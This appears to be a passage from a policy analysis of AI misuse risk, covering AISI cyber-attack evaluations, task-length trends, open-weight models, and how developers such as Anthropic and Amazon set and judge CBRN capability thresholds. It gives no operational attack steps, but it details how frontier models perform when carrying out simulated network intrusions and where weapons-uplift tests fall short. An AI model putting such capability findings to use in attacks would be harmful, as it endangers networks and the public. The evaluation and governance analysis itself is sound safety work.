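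Ten attempts per model are also too few to rule out luck for most of these differences. If Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview were equally likely to finish, a split at least as uneven as their 0 and 3 completions would occur about one time in five. For the two versions of Mythos Preview, which finished 3 and 6 times, such a split would occur more than one time in three. Luck is a poor explanation only for the largest difference, 0 completions for Opus 4.6 against 6 for the newer Mythos Preview, which would occur about one time in 90.

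The token budget also affects the comparison. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked at five models on this exercise and found that three were still improving at that limit. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because it could get no further, while the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top. On 71 shorter cyber tasks, newer models solved harder problems, and did so more reliably. A small budget can therefore make two generations of models look closer in ability than they are.

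### The length of task a model can finish

Once models regularly finish an exercise, it can't measure further progress, so AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, using a separate set of shorter tasks. A task's length is the time a human expert would need. Testers timed experts on more than a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest. AISI runs each model on the whole set and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

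In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which means it nearly triples in a year. By February 2026, AISI estimated that it had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold in a year. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. If we start from the 16 minutes of Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the faster trend leads to about 45 minutes by April 2026. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time, but even a starting point four times as high leads only to about three hours. AISI's set contains six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

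That success makes the excess hard to measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI can't see where either model would start to fail, and a larger sample of long tasks might include some they fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the allowance in The Last Ones, because without that cap the models succeed too often for it to calculate a task length. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

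Even when doublings come at a regular pace, each one adds more hours of work than the one before. Going from 16 minutes to 32 adds 16 minutes, while going from 8 hours to 16 adds a full working day. Someone whose goal takes an expert 20 hours would notice little change from the early doublings and a great deal from the last few.

### Whether Mythos Preview was a jump

In July 2026, AISI counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber skills it had seen since it began testing in 2023. The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had failed that attack, and no other model had finished it before. The first version succeeded 73% of the time on single expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

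The jump between models is much smaller on easier single tasks. According to the trade publication UC Today, Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's tasks at the second of four difficulty levels, roughly on par with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Its lead appeared in long sequences of steps. Scores that high leave little room for a better model to stand out. Small gains on separate steps can also add up to a large gain in completion, as in the ten-stage example earlier.

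Gary Marcus had found OpenAI's GPT-4 trial more worrying than OpenAI did, but in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* he argued against alarm. He was responding to METR's graph of the length of software tasks that models can complete, on which Mythos Preview also scored very high. He pointed out that the graph covers only software, and that a model needs to succeed only half the time to be counted as able to do a task, which is a low standard for reliable work. He also argued that Mythos Preview is "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one general score, and credited that comparison to a graph by the writer Ramez Naam.

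The complaint about reliability is weaker against AISI's cyber trend, which requires success 80% of the time, but it does apply to The Last Ones, where even the newer version failed 4 times in 10. How much that matters depends on the consequences of a failure. An attacker who can start again may not mind a 40% failure rate, even though it would make software unusable for a bank.

Marcus could also have cited AISI's figures in support. AISI calculated from METR's software tasks that the doubling time is 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. A single model has a limited effect on a fitted trend, but a huge leap in software skill should have changed it more than that.

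The general index and the cyber tests can both be right, because a broad index averages over many subjects and a large gain in one barely shows. A fairly ordinary improvement in general ability may also have carried models past the last few obstacles in a 32-step attack, which would produce a real jump in completions without a jump in underlying ability. I find this more plausible than either extreme. It doesn't fully explain why both models also beat AISI's trend in task length, since that measure should rise smoothly if skill does. Some of that excess probably reflects a real acceleration in cyber skill, though six long tasks are too few to say how much. A peculiarity of Anthropic's training is an unlikely cause, since GPT-5.5 came from a different developer in the same month.

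### Open-weight models on the same tests

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI measured the gap by matching each open model to an earlier closed model that performed similarly. On 70 single tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the single tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

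Both open models therefore looked older on the long exercise than on the single tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few long exercises. It also warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open models would repeat the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, partly answered that question within weeks. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after the first Mythos Preview did. But its average number of steps was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months old, and far below the best American models' average of 28.5. Whether open models have caught up with the first Mythos Preview depends on whether one completion is enough to count as catching up. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true completion rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

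UK AISI / CAISI also used a test with 41 tasks in which a model starts from a known software flaw and earns credit for how far it gets towards exploiting it. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome on any task, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. Someone looking only at the partial scores would think Kimi K3 was much closer to the most capable models than it is.

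These results suggest that older models give real but incomplete help. Opus 4.6 could take an attack about halfway without human involvement, and an open-weight model can now do the same. That may help a beginner very little if they can't continue the attack, but an experienced attacker could take over where the model stalls, saving the hours those 16 steps would have taken.

### Being shown where to look

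Stanislav Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. He has a commercial stake in this claim because his company, AISLE, sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested much smaller models on isolated parts of the job. He took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate the abilities of Mythos Preview, cut out the relevant code, and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most with open weights.

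All eight models spotted the simpler flaw. Only one fully worked out a subtler flaw, and another mostly did. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models a repaired version of the simpler code, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

A model that calls almost everything dangerous will also flag every real flaw, so the perfect score on the simpler flaw is less impressive than it looks. False alarms matter far more when nobody has narrowed the search. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 pieces of code contains a serious flaw. A model that always catches it but also flags 1% of sound code will produce about 100 false leads, which is already a lot to check. At the false-alarm rate in Fort's repaired-code test, it would produce more than 6,000, though that test was unusually hard because the repaired code closely resembled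 the flawed version.

It is like showing a beginner the one broken part of a car engine and asking what is wrong with it. She may well get it right, but that doesn't mean she could have found the part among hundreds of working ones, and she would still have to fit the replacement and get the car running.

Fort acknowledges that his tests don't show small models finding and exploiting flaws from start to finish, but he argues that software can narrow the search, and that many cheap models searching everywhere may find more than one expensive model that has to guess where to look. That could be true for a company with specialists who know how to build such software and discard false alarms. It suggests that small open models already help skilled people substantially, but it isn't evidence that they help people without those skills.

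*CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in two categories of single task, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%, and that the two models were about level in a third. Astra also solved one complete scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

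### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

A model working on a computer usually gets feedback within seconds on whether an action worked, and it can try again at once. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such feedback can help on a broad exam of expert knowledge. Letting models resubmit answers raised scores by 25 percentage points when the researchers told them whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't. Feedback made no significant difference on three of the five benchmarks in that experiment, so its benefit depends on the task.

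Starting over is also cheap. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. If attempts are independent, a model that finishes one in ten, like Kimi K3, has a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. In a laboratory, each retry takes far more time and uses up materials, so a 10% completion rate hinders an attacker much less in cyber than in biology.

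Retrying is riskier on a real network than in AISI's exercise. The Last Ones has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and has a route to the goal built in. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each step, it would survive all 32 steps 19% of the time, and a model that finishes 60% of undefended attempts would finish about 12%. A model that crosses a sharp threshold in the exercise might still be far from crossing one against a company that monitors its network.

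The larger difference is in what the tests measure. A language model can carry out a cyberattack itself, so a better model can let its user achieve more even if the user learns almost nothing. RAND researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report something close to this in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. In an earlier trial, people worked on cyber challenges with the leading chatbots of August 2025. Any uplift was too small to be statistically significant, and even technical users with eight hours almost never solved the harder challenges. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, software that lets a model act on a computer, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity.

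If novices can get the same results, uplift on these challenges went from undetectable to almost complete in less than a year. That would be a clear step, but the models in the second test were newer and also did the work themselves instead of giving advice. Running a 2025 model in the same software would show how much each change contributed. The second test also had no novices, only researchers who supplied simple prompts and restarted the software when it got stuck. In one case, a model saved time by building on what another model had already done to the target.

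Cyber results are good evidence that steady progress on stages can turn into a sudden rise in completion. But they are a weak basis for predicting when that would happen in a laboratory, because a biology novice can't hand over the work to the model in the same way and has to do it with the model's help.

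## What company safety thresholds assume about steps

AI developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone knows how much it would help with misuse. Many have therefore published *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that they say will trigger stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum compared six developers' biological thresholds in May 2025 and found that most were variations on one idea, that a model significantly helps people with little scientific training make biological weapons. A company may set such a threshold because it believes danger begins at that point, or simply because it needs a rule.

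### The wording of the lines

The table gives the main thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's current wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the rest comes from the Frontier Model Forum's comparison.

| Developer | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human intervention |
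| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN-3: significantly assists people with basic scientific backgrounds | CBRN-4: substantially uplifts moderately resourced state programmes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CB-1: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons | CB-2: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require |
| Google DeepMind, May 2025 | Critical capability level: significantly assists an actor with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | – |

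Anthropic's footnotes to CB-2 specify that the user is a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes. A model meets the threshold if it lets this team do everything from designing a weapon to using it, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

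Almost none of these thresholds includes a number. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers still have to judge what "significant" means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on how they manage risk, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The AI developer Magic is an exception to the vague wording. It counts a model as critical if, among other things, the model makes certain attacks at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert, according to the cyber thresholds collected in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

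The same collection shows two ways of thinking about danger. OpenAI's High level for cyber includes a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which suggests that the danger arrives in a step. Google DeepMind refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which could grow gradually until it reaches the threshold.

### A jump in danger or a rule for acting

The risk may jump at a safety threshold, as it does when a lorry becomes too heavy for a bridge. Or it may rise gradually, with the threshold set because people need a rule, as with legal alcohol limits for drivers.

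Whether uplift grows gradually or in steps affects how much more of it a company releases if it adds safeguards late. Take two of the invented curves from earlier, the straight rise of 8 points per generation and the single jump of 40 points at the fourth. Suppose a company plans to add safeguards at the fourth generation but doesn't add them until the fifth. On the straight rise, its fourth model gives 32 points of uplift without safeguards, when the company had accepted 24 from the third. On the single jump, the fourth model gives 40 points, when the company had accepted none.

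A company that expects help with misuse to jump needs a wide safety margin, which Stelling and colleagues recommend because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. If the help grows gradually, acting one model generation late matters less, but a single threshold leaves all the help below it without extra safeguards.

Companies mostly seem to treat their thresholds as rules for when to act. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the novice threshold mainly to decide when to test further or add safeguards, because information alone may not get anyone past practical obstacles such as finding a laboratory. In a note from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests were not designed to show that a model was a safe distance below the threshold. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving "more smoothly with scale", an argument that depends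 on skill rising gradually.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more cautious. It lists the possibility of sudden changes in capabilities with scale as a limitation of its analysis. But that part of the report is about models acting against their developer's intentions, not weapons.

### Anthropic's decisions near the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under this policy in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. But it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model and could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the stronger safeguards.

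Putting a number on a threshold doesn't always make it clearer, as one of Anthropic's tests shows. In the planning trial, Anthropic had treated a fivefold gain as the sign of significant added risk, and people using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Epoch AI pointed out that the control group had scored about 25%. Five times that is 125%, so no model could have reached the threshold unless the scale went above 100%.

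In practice, Anthropic acted once it could not rule out danger. This makes the effective threshold lower than the official one, and the gap depends on how precise the tests are. Oddly, poor tests can lead to earlier safeguards, because better tests might have justified waiting.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which explains the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, describes biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

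A long period in which it's unclear whether models have crossed a threshold could result from either a gradual rise in their help with misuse or imprecise tests of a sudden one, so we can't tell from the ambiguity which is happening. In its current policy, Anthropic no longer promises specific tests that will settle whether a model has crossed a line. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

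In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but concluded that it fell short of CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the CB-2 threshold. It also wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Considerable evidence suggested that the model had crossed the threshold. Non-specialist biologists had beaten specialists in the crop-protection exercise, and several experts said the model did work they would otherwise have hired a consultant to do. It also remained accurate on a computer task that involved predicting protein behavior, even when given misleading data that had worsened earlier models' results.

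Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, tended to follow a user's plan even after detecting flaws in it, and overlooked how errors accumulate over a long project. Anthropic could not check before release whether the model's biological designs would work. It also expected the model to perform worse in ordinary use than in tests, where skilled people help it do its best.

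Anthropic used different defaults for the two thresholds. Its default was to class Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence against doing so. For CB-2, it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, despite substantial evidence that it had. The different defaults are defensible, because treating every uncertain case as a crossing would make the higher threshold useless, but a reader who knows only the two verdicts would miss the difference.

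The verdict also had limited practical effect. The public version, Fable 5, uses the same underlying model, but Anthropic added filters that send advanced biology requests to an older Opus model. The company's plan for models past CB-2 is similar but extends protections to more uses.

The larger difference is in the security Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. For models past CB-2, it recommends enough security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal them. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and highly capable state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5 without safeguards, for example by stealing its weights. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations on its own, but if Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, falling short of them would have been much harder to justify.

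Anthropic had also revised the threshold's wording on novel weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before publishing its judgement on Mythos 5. According to the version history, the change was meant to match the threat more closely. The CBRN-4 threshold of 2025 had included substantially speeding up a state programme's existing work. In June, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons and materially increase their chances of success. A model with those abilities would probably have crossed the 2025 threshold.

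Speeding up work is a matter of degree, while replacing a scarce expert is closer to a yes-or-no question, so the newer wording can make a gradual rise look like a step. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since almost any capable model speeds up some expert work. It had also rewritten the whole policy in February, so the May revision may account for only part of the difference.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Anthropic does publish marked-up versions of most changes, so outsiders can at least see what is different.

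### The price of acting early

Anthropic gave Fable 5's filters broad coverage so that it could release the model sooner, and expected to make them more precise later. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though work such as virology and toxicology remained off limits. Many of the removed blocks had probably stopped legitimate research, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many risky requests now get through as well.

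Two months of unnecessary blocks is a burden on researchers, but Anthropic could lift the blocks more easily than it could have undone the release of a dangerous capability that someone had already used. This favours acting early when harm would be severe, provided that the company later corrects the filters.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic later explained why it had given Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 lighter restrictions. It said they were not capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, whereas newer models could handle far more complex scientific work.

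Anthropic's statement is better evidence of what the company counts as meaningful help than of how uplift grew. It sounds like a step between late 2025 and mid-2026, but in Anthropic's own protocol trial, trained biologists with Opus 4 scored nearly twice as high as those without it. "Meaningfully" therefore seems to exclude some measurable help, perhaps because writing instructions for a published method is easier than doing new research.

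### Amazon's attempt to fix the line in advance

Amazon removed some discretion from this process by setting its criteria before collecting data. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes how non-specialists planned simulated attacks with an unreleased model. Most had taken at least one relevant college-level course, but none had finished a degree in the field.

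In each of four weapon domains, Amazon divided participants into three groups. One used the model from the start, and another had only ordinary internet search. The third planned with search for six hours, then spent four hours on a second day revising the plan with the model. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

Amazon counted uplift as material if the gain on any measure was statistically significant and at least a tenth of that measure's range. The gain also had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.

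| Domain | Model from start | Search only | Search, then model | Conversations rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 49 | 45 | 45 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 35 | 42 | 43 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 46 | 44 | 45 | 26% | No |

The groups add up to 531, but the paper gives a total of 527. The paper describes the radiological result as only slightly above the threshold, so the gain was probably not far above a tenth of the scale.

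The same model therefore crossed the threshold for radiological plans but not for plans in the other three domains. Its chemical conversations reached expert level about as often as its radiological ones, so good instruction did not guarantee better plans. If models cross the threshold at different times in different domains, overall danger could rise in several small steps even if each domain has one sharp step. Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, so they omit radiological weapons, the one domain in which Amazon confirmed uplift.

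Amazon also used a separate reliability test. Experts estimated each plan's chance of successful delivery, and Amazon compared the average for plans made using the model to a threshold based on historical records.

| Domain | Rated chance with model | Historical line |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 17% |

The radiological line was the lowest because only 3 of 42 known plots had led to use. If the line had been 7% for every weapon type, the chemical and nuclear plans would have crossed it too, and the biological plans would have matched it. A verdict can therefore depend heavily on where a company sets the line, even if it sets the line in advance. These ratings leave out the search-only group, so they don't measure uplift.

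A larger problem is that no fourth group revised plans without the model, so an improvement on the second day could have come from four more hours of work. In at least one domain, the model had significant effects in opposite directions on new and revised plans. Technical experts gave radiological plans an average 28% chance of delivery if they were written with the model from the start and 17% if they were revised with it. People revising their plans may have stuck to weak first ideas, but the gap could also reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

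Amazon could also find "no material uplift" when there was some, partly because it made its significance test stricter to allow for many comparisons. If it corrected for 30 measures and scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, a real gain of 10 points would be significant only about 37% of the time with the biological group sizes. Amazon also required revised plans to improve, which would make a finding of material uplift even less likely.

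Amazon changed the model's training and content filters after the trial, and reports that the new version no longer crossed the thresholds. The paper gives no scores for that retest. The criteria are still clearly better than terms like "significant" or "meaningful", because another team could apply them and reach a different verdict.

### When one missing piece decides the verdict

Some critics argue that when a threshold requires help with a complete weapon, a company can too easily defend the claim that its model hasn't crossed it. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make and use such a weapon, so evidence that it does always comes from partial tests. The company can then argue that the threshold hasn't been crossed by pointing to just one part of the work that the model does badly or that nobody has tested.

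Strong evidence that a model can handle each part may still leave considerable doubt that it can handle all of them. If reviewers are 90% sure about each of five parts, and their doubts are independent, they should be only 59% sure that the model can handle all five.

The reply is that one missing piece, like the 5% stage in the earlier ten-stage example, can stop a project. A company that ignored such a gap might restrict useful research for no benefit.

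The dispute then depends on whether users can supply what the model lacks. Mythos 5's main weaknesses were original ideas and strategic judgement. A novice would probably have neither, but CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, some of which might have both. Against those teams, the model's weaknesses would offer less protection than its test results suggest. A better test would give such teams the model and see whether they still failed at those points.

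### Which earlier model to compare with

Comparing a new model with the previous one takes little work, and it may be all that evaluators can do when models already score near the maximum on old tests. But small gains can add up unnoticed. Suppose each release raises users' success rate by 4 percentage points, and a company treats any gain under 5 points as no significant change. After five releases, the success rate has risen by 20 points without the company finding a significant change in any of them.

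Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis if a model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed. If even a brief discussion of a release counts as analysis, each release is compared with the one before it, and gains could add up without triggering a new analysis, as in the example above. If only a thorough study counts, the second release in that example is 8 points ahead of the last model Anthropic studied thoroughly, which triggers a new analysis.

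A fixed starting point avoids the problem. OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and for CB-2 Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon compares with what is publicly available now. Suppose 5% of people could complete a task in 2023, 20% can with today's public models, and 25% can with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 points compared with 2023 and 5 points compared with today's public models.

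The first number measures how much society's risk has changed, while the second measures how much a company could prevent by holding back its own model. But once public tools have passed a fixed threshold, every good new model passes it too, so it no longer helps to distinguish one release from another. Experimenters also can't give a control group the internet as it was in 2021.

Comparison with competitors raises the same difficulty. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry, because each company can point to the others. Anthropic replies that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, and it bears on whether pausing would help, but it doesn't reduce the accumulated uplift.

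### Warning levels and probabilities

One proposed remedy is to keep the highest thresholds and add warning levels below them, each tied to a specific bottleneck. A developer might commit to stronger safeguards if a model halves the time people need to complete a stage, or if its advice no longer needs much correction from an expert. Companies can measure both without testing a complete weapon, and a partial result would then be a reason for caution rather than evidence that the model hasn't crossed a threshold. Microsoft already has three levels, the lowest of which is some help for an expert working on a known threat.

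This suits a gradual rise, because safeguards can increase as a model gives more help. It would also catch some steps early if people began completing individual stages before anyone completed the whole task.

More levels also mean more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each of four independent tests, it has a 19% chance of failing at least one. With eight tests, the chance is 34%. Requiring a second trial before acting would reduce false alarms but delay the safeguards. A company could apply temporary safeguards while it waits, which would avoid the delay but block some research. The public would also find five levels harder to follow than two, especially if companies defined them differently.

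Jackson and colleagues propose estimating probabilities with a Bayesian network, a set of linked quantities in which evidence about one changes the estimates of the others. For a cyber risk, the quantities might include the attacker's skill, the model's ability and the strength of the defences. A company could then update its risk estimate after each test and act when the estimate passed an agreed level.

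A simple calculation shows how the updating works. Suppose reviewers begin with a 20% probability that a model gives dangerous uplift. A trial has a 60% chance of detecting it if it exists, and a 10% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. After a positive result, the probability is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

A negative result halves the probability to 10%, so some concern remains. A company that acts at 30% would add safeguards in the first case but not in the second. A probability is more informative than "not crossed", and it works whether uplift rises gradually or suddenly, as long as the reviewers' assumptions allow for both.

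The method's weakness is its inputs. A second positive trial of the same quality would raise the estimate from 60% to 90%, but only if it added independent evidence. If it mostly repeated the first trial with similar questions, the estimate should stay close to 60%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge important limitations, and they demonstrate the method on phishing without proposing a definitive threshold. For biological weapons, experts would have to guess many of the probabilities. Updating is quick once the network exists, so the method need not add much delay. But a company could move the result across the threshold by changing a few assumptions that outsiders would struggle to check.
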